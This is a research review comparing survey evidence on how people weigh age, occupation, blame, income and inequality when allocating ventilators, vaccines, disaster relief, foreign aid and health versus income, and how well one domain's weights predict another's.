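The direction of the age preference mostly differs between ventilators and vaccines. Norman, Robinson and colleagues, in *Public Preferences for Allocating Ventilators in an Intensive Care Unit*, gave 1,050 Australians 12 choices each between pairs of patients and found that being 70 rather than 30 was equivalent to losing up to 30 percentage points of survival chance. Huseynov, Palma and Nayga (2020), in *General Public Preferences for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources During COVID-19*, reported that Americans also favored younger patients for ventilators. Part of this preference is about prognosis. In *Which features of patients are morally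 relevant in ventilator triage?*, a British survey, 64% of the explanations people gave for why age should count were medical.

For vaccines, Duch and colleagues found a preference for older candidates in every country except China, where respondents preferred candidates aged 25 and 40 to older ones. They suggested that this may be because their Chinese sample was very young or because people were wary of giving a new vaccine to the elderly. The Dutch respondents showed no overall preference between a 27-year-old and a 77-year-old for the vaccine, so results differ even between surveys about the same resource.

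The Dutch average combines age groups that disagreed about vaccine priority. For intensive care, respondents in every age group preferred the 27-year-old to the 77-year-old. For the vaccine, being 77 rather than 27 raised a candidate's chance of selection by 20.7 percentage points among respondents aged 16 to 40 and lowered it by 7.5 percentage points among those over 60. The younger respondents therefore reversed their age preference between the two resources, while the older ones favored the younger candidate for both. Duch and colleagues found much smaller differences between age groups in their vaccine survey.

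Surveys about ventilators and vaccines appear to conflict over whether health-care workers should get priority, but the conflict may come from the type of question. *Polarized Citizen Preferences for the Ethical Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources* (Awad, Bago and colleagues, 2022) asked people to rate criteria for allocating ventilators from 0 (should not be considered) to 100 (should be considered). It surveyed representative samples of 1,000 people each in Brazil, France, Japan and the United States, and 7,599 volunteers from 20 countries through the Moral Machine, a website that collects moral judgments about self-driving cars. It found little support for giving health-care workers priority, whether for their past sacrifices or for the help they might give later. Duch and colleagues had respondents select candidates for vaccines, and found that respondents in all 13 countries favored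 health workers and other key workers. Being a key worker rather than not working raised a candidate's chance of selection by roughly 20 percentage points.

People probably value health-care work when allocating ventilators as well as vaccines, although these two studies alone could suggest that they value it only for vaccines. Respondents to the Dutch survey favored nurses almost equally for both resources, and Norman and colleagues found that being a health-care worker was among the patient characteristics that mattered most for ventilators.

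Awad and colleagues' scoring may explain much of the conflict. They counted a criterion as accepted only if a respondent rated it above both a lottery and first-come, first-served, and average ratings for first-come, first-served ranged from 50 to 66 in the representative samples. A respondent could therefore give health-care work a moderate rating and still count as rejecting it. In a choice experiment, the same mild approval would lead that person to pick a nurse over an otherwise equal candidate.

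In each representative sample, the two largest groups were people who accepted none of the five criteria (23% to 35%) and people who accepted all five (12% to 23%). An average weight on any one criterion would describe few people in either group.

The vaccine and ventilator findings on income are compatible, but they come from different questions. Duch and colleagues found that respondents in most countries gave vaccine priority to people with lower incomes, most clearly in Brazil, Chile, Colombia, India and Uganda. Awad and colleagues asked whether patients' ability to pay should affect who gets a ventilator, and the idea was very unpopular. In every country in the vaccine survey, at least two-thirds of respondents wanted only governments to distribute vaccines. People in both surveys thus opposed selling priority. But a person can oppose priority for the rich without wanting priority for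 the poor, so we can't tell from the ventilator ratings whether low income would help a patient get a ventilator.

### Why the sizes are not comparable

The Australian figure for age (up to 30 points) and the 13-country figure (about ten) measure different quantities. The Australian figure is the difference in survival chance that offsets a 40-year age difference. The 13-country figure is the change in the probability that respondents choose a candidate. Unlike a ratio, that probability also depends on how consistently people answer.

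Expressing the weights in a shared unit would not be enough to make them comparable. The Australian ventilator figure is about 1.3 years of age for each point of survival chance, whereas the British kidney patients surveyed by Clark and colleagues traded about nine years for each point. This roughly sevenfold gap may have little to do with how people value age, because the kidney ratio rests on a very narrow range of survival rates and concerns the survival of the transplant.

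The weight measured for an occupation also depends on the comparison group. In the Dutch vaccine experiment, being a nurse was worth 22.3 points compared with being unemployed but only 10.1 compared with being an administrative assistant. Duch and colleagues compared key workers with people who were not working. Candidates with other jobs that they could not do from home also had an advantage over those without work, so the effect of key work would have been smaller with that group as the baseline.

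The weight on an attribute also reflects what respondents infer from it when the questionnaire leaves information out. Duch and colleagues listed the risk of death separately, so their weight on age should reflect relatively little of that risk. Reeskens and colleagues listed no risk for vaccine candidates, so respondents could take old age as a sign of higher risk. This should have helped their 77-year-old candidate, yet the older candidate did better in Duch and colleagues' 13-country survey. Either the two populations differed or other parts of the questions had a larger effect.

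Even experiments on the same resource in the same country can describe patients by different attributes. In *Who Gets the Last Bed?*, Street, Street and Flynn (2021) asked 306 Australians to allocate a final intensive care bed and described patients by age, occupation, caregiver status, previous health and prognosis. Norman and colleagues included smoking and disability. Respondents who read about a patient's previous health have less reason to infer it from age, so the weight on age could differ between the two experiments even if the respondents had identical values.

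### Lotteries and medical judgment

In one survey about vaccines and another about ventilators, people tended to prefer some medical basis for allocation to chance. Thomas and colleagues described a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses of vaccine. Half of their 15,380 respondents rated a lottery, and the other half rated a committee of physicians that would select the nurses likely to benefit most. Average agreement was higher for the committee in all 14 countries, though the differences in China, India and Uganda were not statistically clear. Awad and colleagues found that prognosis was the least controversial criterion for ventilators and that most people rated a lottery below first-come, first-served.

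Lottery ratings were higher for vaccines. Thomas and colleagues found average agreement of 22 in France, 35 in Brazil and 50 in the United States. Awad and colleagues, whose representative samples included all three countries, found average ratings between 13 and 19 for a ventilator lottery. Both teams used a scale from 0 to 100, but one asked how appropriate a particular lottery was and the other asked whether a lottery should be considered at all. The ventilator respondents also rated a lottery alongside six alternatives, while the vaccine respondents saw only one procedure. All the vaccine candidates were nurses in the same clinic, which makes a random choice among them easier to accept.

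That last difference may be the most important. Kappes and colleagues found that more than four in five respondents would toss a coin between two medically identical candidates, for either resource. This is compatible with low ratings for lotteries, because a lottery among all patients ignores any differences in need and prognosis, and identical candidates have none. But people don't always choose chance in a tie. Thomas and colleagues described an earlier experiment in which most Dutch students judged two patients equally deserving of a single hospital bed, yet only 17% chose to flip a coin.

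## Do medical judgments predict judgments about rescue and disaster aid?

Fire services and relief agencies also decide who gets scarce help, but they follow different rules from hospitals. No published study appears to have compared the same people's judgments about medical resources and disaster aid using matched attributes. The closest evidence is an experiment that paired a hospital dilemma with a house fire. Some surveys have used the same attributes for medical care and housing, and separate surveys have covered disaster relief and foreign aid.

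### An oxygen tank and a fire truck

*Trolleys, Triage and Covid-19* (Kneer and Hannikainen, 2021) uses hospital and fire stories with the same structure. In one hospital story, an oxygen tank is on its way to a single COVID-19 patient, and someone must decide whether to send it to five patients at another hospital instead. In the matching story, a fire truck is heading for a small house fire but could go to a larger one, where it would save more people. Another pair of stories differs only in that help has already begun, so saving the larger number means disconnecting the tank from the patient using it, or pulling the truck away from the smaller fire while it is still burning.

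In May 2020, 487 Americans each judged one hospital story and the matching fire story, in random order. The table gives the percentage who said the larger number should be saved, counting only the first story each person read.

| Decision | Oxygen tank | Fire truck |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect help that is on its way | 87 | 65 |
| Withdraw help already being given | 53 | 64 |

Respondents were clearly more willing to redirect the tank than the truck, but the 11-point gap for withdrawing help could be due to chance. In an earlier survey of 906 Americans, Kneer and Hannikainen found that 87% would redirect the tank and 60% would disconnect it. That 60% is even closer to the figure for the fire.

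The larger difference is in how much it mattered that help had already begun. When it had, support fell by 34 points in the hospital and by one point at the fire. On the logit scale, the weight on withdrawing help is about −1.8 in the hospital and almost zero at the fire. A value model fitted to the hospital answers would therefore include a large penalty for withdrawing help, and would wrongly predict that people object to moving a fire truck that is already in use. Averaging the cases where help had and had not begun would hide this difference, because average support was 70% for the tank and about 65% for the truck.

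The result also depends on which question respondents answered. Kneer and Hannikainen asked whether each action was morally permissible and combined the answers into a score from 0 (only doing nothing is permissible) to 1 (only saving the larger number is). For redirecting help, the scores were 0.66 in the hospital and 0.60 at the fire, which is not a reliable difference. For withdrawing help, the scores of 0.50 in the hospital and 0.60 at the fire did differ reliably, whereas answers to the "should" question differed only for redirecting. On both questions, however, support was lower for withdrawing help than for redirecting it by a larger margin in the hospital than at the fire.

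People who read the hospital story first were more willing to redirect both the tank and the truck than people who read the fire story first. They may have wanted to be consistent, or the first story may have changed how they saw the second. Either way, a survey that asks the same people about two domains can create some of the agreement it is meant to measure. Kneer and Hannikainen did not report how closely each person's two answers were related, although their data are public.

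### Was the hospital story simply more realistic?

Kneer and Hannikainen's explanation was psychological realism. Oxygen shortages were in the news in spring 2020, so respondents may have taken the hospital story more seriously and thought harder about saving lives. Kneer and Hannikainen ruled out the possibility that the pandemic had made people generally more willing to sacrifice one life to save several. They gave separate samples traditional dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley from five workers toward one. Support for the sacrifice was 62% in May 2019, before the pandemic, and 63% in May 2020.

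The evidence that realism itself explains the difference is weaker. Kneer and Hannikainen expected the hospital stories to seem more real where COVID-19 was more common, but local case rates had no effect on the answers. Realism should also have raised support for withdrawing the tank, but it did not. House fires are realistic too. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* reports two experiments in which setting a dilemma in the pandemic did not make people more willing to sacrifice one life for several. The difference may instead come from something specific to hospitals. Perhaps people feel that a patient has a claim to the oxygen they are already breathing, but that people in a burning house have no such claim to a fire truck.

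Empathy was also related to the answers in opposite directions. Respondents who reported feeling more sympathy for people in trouble (empathic concern) found it slightly more permissible to sacrifice a patient to save others (a correlation of 0.09). In the traditional dilemmas, respondents with more empathic concern found sacrifice slightly less permissible (−0.09). The two correlations differ reliably, but each accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the answers. Because they come from different people, and the comparison was with traditional dilemmas rather than the house fire, they don't show that the same compassionate person would judge the medical case and the fire differently.

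People who agreed with the general idea that harming someone can be justified for the greater good were more likely to say that the larger number should be saved, with correlations of 0.26 in the hospital stories and 0.35 in the traditional dilemmas. This suggests that some part of a person's outlook applies in both settings, though much of the variation remains unexplained.

### The same attributes for medicine and housing

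In *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021) provide the closest comparison of individual recipients. They gave each of 747 American online workers ten choices about one of four resources: a life-saving device or treatment for COVID-19, a device that relieves mild discomfort from it, housing for people with nowhere to live, or help with community college tuition. The candidates varied on the same eight attributes for every resource. None of the resources was disaster aid, but relief agencies also provide housing.

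For all four resources, respondents favored people with two children over people with none and gave the lowest priority to people with a history of violent crime. They favored older candidates for pain relief and housing but disfavored them for the life-saving device and tuition.

Whether a resource is medical therefore doesn't predict whether people will favor younger or older recipients. Age weights from the life-saving device would have predicted the right direction for tuition but the wrong one for pain relief, even though pain relief is medical. This may be because younger people have more years to benefit from a saved life or a college course, while pain and homelessness seem at least as bad for a 70-year-old. Hannan and colleagues did not test this and said the pattern was hard to explain.

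The effect of health also varied by resource, so a single weight on "poor health" would not capture it. Diabetes raised a candidate's chance of getting the life-saving device, and physical disability raised the chance of getting housing. Respondents probably considered what each condition implied about the need for that resource.

These results come from an unrepresentative sample of fewer than 200 people per resource. One finding also conflicts with other medical surveys. Hannan and colleagues found that doctors and nurses were no more likely than people in other occupations to get the COVID-19 devices, whereas Dutch and Australian respondents clearly favored health-care workers for intensive care. Such disagreements within medicine make it harder to attribute every difference between medicine and housing to the resource.

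An older experiment found more consistency. Skitka and Tetlock (1993), in *Providing Public Assistance*, summarized their earlier study of AZT (a drug for AIDS), donor organs and low-income housing. For each resource, they described 16 claimants, who differed in whether they had caused their own need, how urgent it was and how effective help would be. When there wasn't enough for everyone, both liberals and conservatives turned down claimants they considered responsible for their own need. Among the others, they helped those with urgent needs who were likely to benefit.

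When there was enough for all 16 claimants, conservatives still turned down those who were responsible for their own need, but liberals helped everyone. Liberals considered responsibility only when resources were short. This is a problem for applying weights from organ allocation to disaster relief. Donor organs are always scarce, but a government can decide to spend more on relief, so the weight people give to responsibility could change even if they regarded the two resources in the same way.

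### Who should get disaster relief?

Surveys about disaster relief usually describe communities rather than individuals, and they measure answers in money. Comparing them with medical surveys of different respondents can show whether an attribute counts in the same direction in both domains, but not whether the tradeoff ratios match or whether each respondent is consistent across domains.

*Retrospection, fairness, and economic shocks* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2022) found that Americans wanted disaster relief to depend mainly on how badly a place was hit and how poor it was. The 2,618 respondents each saw four pairs of counties struck by a natural disaster and divided $10 million between the two counties in each pair. The table shows how several characteristics affected the amount a county received.

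| County characteristic | Change in relief |
|---|---|
| $1 million in damage, rather than $100,000 | +$430,000 |
| $4 million in damage, rather than $100,000 | +$720,000 |
| $24 million in damage, rather than $100,000 | +$1,220,000 |
| Average household income of $10,000, rather than $100,000 | +$510,000 |
| Unemployment of 9%, rather than 3% | +$100,000 |
| Five deaths, rather than none | +$100,000 |

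Relief rose with damage, but much less than proportionally. Increasing damage 240-fold, from $100,000 to $24 million, added only $1.22 million in relief, so a model that assumed a fixed amount of relief per dollar of damage would fit badly. Over the whole range, a tenfold increase in damage added about $510,000 on average, about as much as a fall in household income from $100,000 to $10,000. No medical survey described so far provides a comparable ratio.

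The directions mostly agree with the medical evidence. Giving more to badly damaged counties resembles treating the sickest first, and Duch and colleagues found that respondents in most countries favored people with lower incomes for vaccines. But damage is only loosely similar to sickness, because a patient's sickness indicates what will happen without treatment, while damage is a loss that has already occurred and that money can partly repair.

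Deaths are an even worse match, because a ventilator might prevent a death, whereas the deaths in the county survey had already happened. That may be why five deaths raised a county's priority for relief no more than six points of unemployment did. If an analyst treated the two kinds of death as the same attribute, a model fitted to ventilator choices would probably allocate far too much money to counties where people had died.

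Respondents' general principles did predict their choices about relief. Among those who agreed more strongly that richer victims should get less support, the poorest counties received $690,000 more than the richest. Among the rest, the difference was $320,000. Similarly, Bechtel and Mannino found that damage had about twice as much effect among people who strongly agreed that the worst affected should get more. Stated principles might therefore help predict weights in a new domain, but Bechtel and Mannino tested them only on disaster relief.

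Actual donations follow deaths more closely. *The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid* reports that the amount donated after natural disasters depended on the number of people killed and not on the number of affected survivors, the people the money can help. The apparent conflict with the county survey may arise because donors usually hear about one disaster at a time, often with the death toll in the headline, while Bechtel and Mannino's respondents saw two counties side by side, with the damage and income of each.

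Comparing disasters seems to direct attention to survivors. The Nation's Health described an experiment in which some participants first ranked two earthquakes, one of which had fewer deaths but more people affected than the other. Afterward, 66.7% said that more money should go to the disaster with more people affected. The oxygen story also presented the numbers side by side, with one patient in one hospital and five in another. In both domains, people may consider the number helped when they can compare options, but ignore it when they respond to a single appeal.

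#### Blame

Responsibility affects allocation in the same direction across the widest range of resources. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Donations to Disaster Victims*, Zagefka and colleagues reported that people donated more after natural disasters, such as droughts, than after disasters caused by people. According to the association's *Donate to Help?*, donors blamed the victims of natural disasters less and thought those victims were doing more to help themselves.

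Skitka and Tetlock described similar reactions to aid for Iraq after the Persian Gulf War. Of the respondents who justified their decision by citing Iraq's responsibility for the war, 63% gave nothing, compared with 23% of those who cited other reasons. Some respondents may have decided first and found their reason afterward.

In the Dutch survey by Reeskens and colleagues, respondents also gave lower priority for both intensive care and vaccines to people who had ignored travel advice. Medical judgments about responsibility therefore correctly suggest that blame will reduce support for disaster victims too. They are less useful for predicting whom people will blame. The traveler in the Dutch survey chose to go to Barcelona, but donors may blame a family caught in a war even though the family has usually done nothing to start it.

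#### Group membership

Group membership is harder to compare because relief surveys often combine several differences. *Who Is Perceived as Deserving?* reports a 2018 experiment in which Americans were less likely to support aid for people affected by Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico than for those affected by Hurricane Harvey in Texas. The two groups differed in ethnicity, language and political status, and respondents may also have remembered the storms differently. The medical surveys varied race separately and found that it had little effect on who respondents thought should get a ventilator or a life-saving device. These results are not enough to conclude that people care more about race when they allocate relief than when they allocate medical care.

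Political favoritism appears in both kinds of survey. Republicans in the county experiment gave $250,000 more to counties that had voted heavily for the Republican presidential candidate. Hannan and colleagues combined results for medical and social resources and found that Democrats and Republicans each favored recipients from their own party. Yet Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about damage and poverty in the county experiment, and Kneer and Hannikainen found few differences between liberals and conservatives over the oxygen tank. Partisanship seems to matter mainly when respondents are told the recipients' politics.

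### Sharing vaccines and aid between countries

Giving vaccines to poorer countries is both a medical decision and a form of foreign aid. *Public opinion towards global distribution of COVID-19 vaccines* (Klumpp, Monfared and Vollmer, 2022) surveyed 1,003 Germans and 1,000 Americans in May and June 2021. In a choice experiment, respondents divided doses between a high-income country and a low-income country with three times the population. On average, Americans gave the low-income country 53.9% of the doses, and Germans gave it 57.5%.

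These shares were much more generous than the actual distribution at the time, but far below the 75% that would have been equal per person, since the low-income country had three-quarters of the people. Each resident of the rich country would get about 2.6 times as many doses as each resident of the poor one with the American split, and about 2.2 times as many with the German split. Many respondents may have started from an even split between countries and adjusted it a little.

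The number of people helped therefore seems to have mattered less here than in the oxygen story, where 87% would redirect the tank to the larger group. But a supply of vaccine can be divided, so respondents who would send an indivisible tank to the larger group could still prefer to give both countries some vaccine.

Self-interest changed only a minority of answers. When the dilemma included a vulnerable family member who was waiting for a vaccine, 20.7% of Americans and 18.2% of Germans reduced the low-income country's share.

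Other German surveys also found considerable support for sharing. In autumn 2021, about 2,000 adults considered whether spare doses should go abroad or serve as boosters at home. The University of Exeter's *People with more empathy more likely to support international sharing* reports that 48% put people in less developed countries first, and that more empathetic respondents were more supportive. In *Public support for global vaccine sharing in the COVID-19 pandemic*, Geissler, Hartmann and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 10,000 people and found that most opposed global inequality in vaccine distribution and supported substantial funding to reduce it. Opposing inequality in general is easier than giving up a booster, so the 48% is probably the better guide to what people would accept when they have to make a tradeoff.

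Choices about foreign aid also involve attributes that medical surveys rarely include. Feeny, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Donor motives, public preferences and the allocation of UK foreign aid*, asked more than 1,600 Britons to weigh a country's need, its ability to use aid effectively and the donor's own interests. The ability to use aid resembles prognosis, since both concern how much good the resource will do. The donor's interests have no obvious equivalent in a survey about allocating kidneys, where the public is not supposed to gain from choosing one patient over another.

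Judgments about aid also depend on the recipient country's government. *The Public's Foreign Aid Priorities* reports that Americans were reluctant to aid undemocratic countries, and Heinrich and Kobayashi, in *How do people evaluate foreign aid to "nasty" regimes?*, found a strong aversion to aiding governments that torture people or rig elections. The people who need the aid are often victims of the same government, so treating this aversion as a judgment about their responsibility would be misleading. A model fitted to medical choices would not include the government as a factor, even if its weights on need and benefit were exactly right.

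## Does a person's weight in one domain predict the same person's weight in another?

Surveys about medical care and disaster relief mostly report averages. The best evidence on individuals concerns inequality aversion, which several teams have measured in the same people for both income and health. In both cases, people decide how much total benefit to give up for a more equal distribution, though neither income nor health is a scarce resource like a donor kidney.

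### The Atkinson parameter

Economists often express inequality aversion as a number called the Atkinson parameter, ε, after the economist Anthony Atkinson. Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, set out the standard formula for the equal amount per person that someone would consider just as good as an unequal distribution:

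E = ((x1^(1−ε) + x2^(1−ε) + … + xn^(1−ε)) / n)^(1/(1−ε))

Here x1 to xn are the amounts that n people have, and E is the equal amount. If ε is 0, E is the ordinary average and only the total matters. As ε rises, E falls toward the amount held by the worst-off person. When ε is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so E is the geometric mean instead.

Suppose one person earns £20,000 and another earns £60,000, and a respondent has an ε of 2. The exponent 1−ε is −1, so the formula averages 1/20,000 and 1/60,000 to get 1/30,000, which makes E £30,000. The respondent would be just as satisfied if both people earned £30,000. That would reduce the total from £80,000 to £60,000, so the respondent would give up a quarter of it for equality. With an ε of 1, E would be about £34,600, and the respondent would give up 13%.

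The same ε can mean a much smaller sacrifice in another domain. If two equally large groups can expect to live 62 and 74 years, a respondent with an ε of 2 would consider 67.5 years for everyone as good as the current distribution, which averages 68. The respondent would give up less than 1% of total life expectancy, because 62 and 74 are proportionally much closer than £20,000 and £60,000. Someone who would give up a quarter of total income but only half a year of average life expectancy is therefore consistent, with an ε of 2 in both domains.

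Robson and colleagues measured ε for health by asking Dutch adults to choose between two programs. One added seven years of healthy life for a group that could expect 74 and three years for a group that could expect 62. The other added three years for the healthier group and, depending on the question, between two and eight for the less healthy group. The median respondent preferred the second program when it gave the less healthy group at least five years, but not when it gave them four. If the switching point is taken as 4.5 years, this respondent would accept a total gain of 7.5 years instead of 10 to reduce the inequality, which corresponds to an ε of 5.36.

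### Income inequality bothers people more, on average

In *Inequality aversion in income, health, and income-related health*, Hurley, Mentzakis and Walli-Attaei (2020) surveyed the public in Ontario and found that people were, on average, more averse to inequality in income than in health. Nearly half of respondents showed very low aversion to health inequality and nearly half showed very high aversion, so almost nobody was close to the average. Predicting a person's health parameter from their income parameter would therefore mainly require working out from their income answers which group they were in.

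*Comparing aversions to outcome inequality and social risk in health and income* (Abásolo and Tsuchiya, 2019) found the same difference in averages when people chose between losses. In 2012, interviewers visited people at home in and around Madrid and Barcelona and collected 414 usable responses. Respondents imagined a community of 1,000 people and chose between two outcomes. Either everyone would lose two weeks to serious illness, or 500 people chosen at random would lose three weeks and the other 500 would lose nothing. Further questions raised the three weeks to four, five and six. A matching set of questions replaced weeks of illness with weeks of household income.

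In the first question, the community loses 2,000 weeks if the loss is spread equally and 1,500 if it is spread unequally. Even so, 38.9% of respondents preferred the equal loss for income, and 20.5% preferred it for health. Across all the questions, about 62% showed some aversion to income inequality and 43.7% showed some aversion to health inequality. Slightly more people (45.9%) favored the unequal distribution of illness than the 43.7% who opposed it.

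Abásolo and Tsuchiya also asked about social risk, where there is an even chance that everyone suffers the loss or that nobody does. Respondents disliked social risk more than inequality for health, but disliked inequality slightly more for income. The order of the two aversions in one domain therefore would not have predicted their order in the other.

The Spanish parameters are not comparable with the Dutch ones because Abásolo and Tsuchiya applied the formula to the healthy weeks left in a year. Their first health question compared 50 healthy weeks for everyone with 49 for half the community and 52 for the other half. This inequality is so mild that someone with no preference between the two options has an ε of about 24, more than four times the Dutch median. Abásolo and Tsuchiya used the parameters to test for differences between domains and didn't treat the values as meaningful in themselves.

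*Specific egalitarianism?* (Costa-Font and Cowell, 2025) used two methods to compare inequality aversion in health and income in England, and reported average estimates of about 0.8 for health and between 0.8 and 1.5 for income. In one method, respondents rated on a scale from 1 to 10 whether reducing inequality or improving the total was more important. In the other, they chose a society for an imaginary grandchild without knowing the grandchild's position in it. The estimates from these choices are not Atkinson parameters; a value of 0.8 means that someone would accept roughly 8% less income or life expectancy in exchange for 10% less inequality.

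The gap between domains almost disappeared when the grandchild method became more precise. The working paper *Specific Egalitarianism?* (Costa-Font and Cowell, 2024) reports averages of 1.50 for income and 0.92 for health in 2016. In 2017, a follow-up question narrowed down each person's answer, and the averages were 0.84 and 0.81, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Even the 2016 gap is hard to interpret, because the health questions that year did not require people to give up life expectancy for equality. In all four pairs, the more equal society had an average life expectancy at least as high as the other's. In one pair, for example, people lived between 60 and 70 years in the more equal society, with an average of 65, and between 40 and 80 in the other, with an average of 60. Two of the four income pairs did require a sacrifice, such as accepting an average of £50,000 instead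 of £60,000.

The method also depended on an arbitrary upper limit. Someone who accepted the £50,000 average in exchange for greater equality could have had any parameter above 0.36. Costa-Font and Cowell assumed that no parameter exceeded 10 and assigned the midpoint, 5.18. With a limit of 5, the same answer would have counted as 2.68. The Spanish and Canadian surveys are therefore better evidence that people are more averse to income inequality than to health inequality. One might expect the reverse from the economist James Tobin's argument that essentials such as health should be shared more equally.

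### How closely a person's two answers agree

Abásolo and Tsuchiya asked the same people about both domains, but they compared the distributions of answers and did not report a correlation between each person's two parameters. Costa-Font and Cowell's working paper doesn't report one either. *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?* (Asaria, Costa-Font and Cowell, 2023) reports correlations for the simpler 1-to-10 scales. It covers a British survey from 2016 and surveys in three countries from May 2020. The table converts the answers to a scale from 0 (only the total matters) to 1 (only inequality matters).

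| Survey | Average for income | Average for health | Correlation between a person's two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2016 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| United Kingdom, 2020 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Italy, 2020 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Germany, 2020 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

People who cared more about income inequality also tended to care more about inequality in life expectancy. A correlation of 0.56 means that one answer accounts for about 32% of the variation in the other, and the German correlation corresponds to about 18%. Background characteristics, including age, education, income and attitude to risk, together accounted for only 3% to 6%. Hurley and colleagues also found only weak links between inequality aversion and individual characteristics. A person's answer in one domain therefore predicts their answer in the other much better than their background characteristics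 do.

The correlation still leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one person. For example, if a British respondent in 2016 gave the most egalitarian answer about income (1 on the original scale), the best prediction for their health answer would be about 3.6, compared with an average of 5.95. This prediction is based on the correlation and the spread of answers in Costa-Font and Cowell's working paper, and it would typically be off by about 2.0 points. Guessing the average without knowing the income answer would typically be off by about 2.4 points, so knowing it reduces the error by only about a sixth.

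In the British surveys, average aversion to inequality rose between 2016 and 2020 by about 0.10 for health and 0.05 for income, but the correlation between the two barely changed. The surveys used different samples, so the changes can't be traced in individuals. Still, a government that estimated health aversion in 2020 by applying the 2016 gap between the averages to 2020 income aversion would have underestimated it.

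#### What the correlation measures

The two questions used nearly the same words and the same scale, which may have made people's answers look more consistent than their values are. Some people may prefer the middle of any scale, where most answers clustered. This habit probably explains only part of the correlation, because the question about willingness to take risks also used a scale from 1 to 10, and its answers correlated only 0.09 to 0.23 with the answers about inequality. Unreliable answers, by contrast, make a correlation look weaker.

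Neither question specified how much inequality there was, which is also a problem. Asaria and colleagues acknowledged that people might give a more egalitarian answer about income only because they know incomes are very unequal. They replied that, if so, respondents in the United Kingdom should have been the most averse to income inequality, but Germans were. This only partly answers the objection, because people in different countries may differ in how much inequality they accept as well as in how much they believe exists.

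People can look inconsistent even within health, and even when the questions are more precise. *Inequality Aversion in Health*, a Norwegian study with 946 usable responses, gave people two sets of tasks that differed in how unequal health was at the start. If ε were a fixed feature of a person's values, the two sets should have produced similar parameters, but the researchers found no convincing agreement between them. A low correlation between people's parameters for income and health would therefore not prove that they value the two domains differently, because their health parameters might have changed just as much if the researchers had asked about a different health inequality.

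Robson and colleagues found a similar contrast between population and individual results when they changed only the groups' labels. Their respondents first compared anonymous groups and then answered the same questions about the richest and poorest fifths of the population. The median ε was 5.36 both times, but only 51.7% of the people whose answers could be compared gave up the same amount of health in both versions. Another 30.6% gave up more when the less healthy group was also poor, and 17.6% gave up less.

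Only 472 of the 1,101 people who finished the survey passed the checks on comprehension, speed and consistency, so these results come from a selected group. Other evidence suggests that the link to income matters more. Hurley and colleagues found that people were more averse to income-related health inequality than to inequality in health or income alone. *Why Object to Inequalities in Health and Well Being* reports a small exercise in which people discussed an imaginary island and widely rejected health inequality caused by financial inequality. A person's health parameter may therefore depend on why they think some people are healthier than others, and most surveys don't give the reason.

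### Two dimensions behind judgments about the pandemic

People's answers may also reflect dispositions that are not specific to any resource. Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. In 2018 Kahane and colleagues argued that utilitarian answers to dilemmas such as the runaway trolley combine two separate tendencies. One is *instrumental harm*, a willingness to harm some people to help more. The other is *impartial beneficence*, a concern for everyone's well-being without favoring oneself or one's family and friends.

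The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures instrumental harm and impartial beneficence separately. One question on instrumental harm is whether it is permissible to torture an innocent person to prevent a bomb from killing hundreds. One on impartial beneficence is whether people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.14 in the original study, so a person's willingness to sacrifice others barely predicts whether they feel a duty to make sacrifices for strangers.

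Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2021), in *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*, tested whether these tendencies predict judgments about real policy questions. In May 2020 they recruited 15,420 people online from ten Latin American countries, nearly all of them from Argentina. Each person rated five actions on a scale from "completely wrong" to "completely right". Coded so that a higher score always favors public health or younger patients, the five dilemmas were:

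- letting the government use private data to trace the virus
- banning public gatherings until there is a vaccine
- reporting a friend who broke isolation rules
- giving ventilators to patients under 30 first, even when older patients have the same chance of recovery
- allowing painful experiments on rodents to speed up a vaccine

Navajas and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of answers on which people differ most, then repeats the search for combinations uncorrelated with those already found. Two components explained more of the variation than expected by chance. People who scored high on one, which the researchers called a concern for human life expectancy, tended to favor all five measures. People who scored high on the other, equitable public health, favored the first three but opposed the animal experiments and priority for younger patients.

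Each component was related to a different part of the utilitarianism scale. In Latin America, people who scored higher for instrumental harm scored higher on the life-expectancy component, and people who scored higher for impartial beneficence scored higher on the equitable component. Neither score made a clear difference to the other component. Navajas and colleagues then preregistered their predictions and repeated the study with 1,300 Americans. The same two components appeared, though in the United States the equitable one explained more of the variation. The equitable component correlated 0.39 with impartial beneficence, and the life-expectancy component correlated 0.20 with instrumental harm.

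Once one component gives all five answers positive weights, any other component must give some of them negative weights, so a second component with mixed signs is not informative on its own. However, the method didn't determine which dilemmas would get positive weights and which would get negative ones, so the successful American prediction is evidence for the pattern.

The pattern also explains why a person's view on one pandemic question may be a poor predictor of their view on another. Two people who both want to ban gatherings may disagree about ventilators, because one wants to save as many years of life as possible and the other wants to protect everyone equally. An analyst who used only their views on gatherings would make the same prediction about ventilators for both. Adding their scores for instrumental harm and impartial beneficence would help tell them apart.

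Correlations of 0.20 and 0.39 would not help much in predicting a person's answers. They account for only 4% and 15% of the variation in the component scores, and each component only partly predicts the answer to any single dilemma. Only the ventilator question was about who should get a scarce resource, so the study does not show that a person's weight on age for ventilators would match their weight on age for vaccines or kidneys.

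Separating the two tendencies may also explain the weak, conflicting correlations with empathy in the oxygen-tank and trolley experiments. Navajas and colleagues noted earlier findings that people with more empathic concern endorse impartial beneficence more but instrumental harm less. A story that draws attention to helping more patients could therefore appeal to compassionate people, while a story about killing someone could put them off.

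### Stable dispositions can produce changing weights

Suppose a person's weight in each domain is the sum of the population's average for that domain, a part that comes from a general disposition shared across domains, and a part specific to the person and the domain. If the disposition correlates 0.75 with the weight in each of two domains, and the specific parts are unrelated, the two weights will correlate 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, which happens to match the British figure for inequality aversion. Even then, 44% of the variation in each weight would come from something else, including noise. If the disposition correlated only 0.3 with each weight, the two weights would correlate just 0.09.

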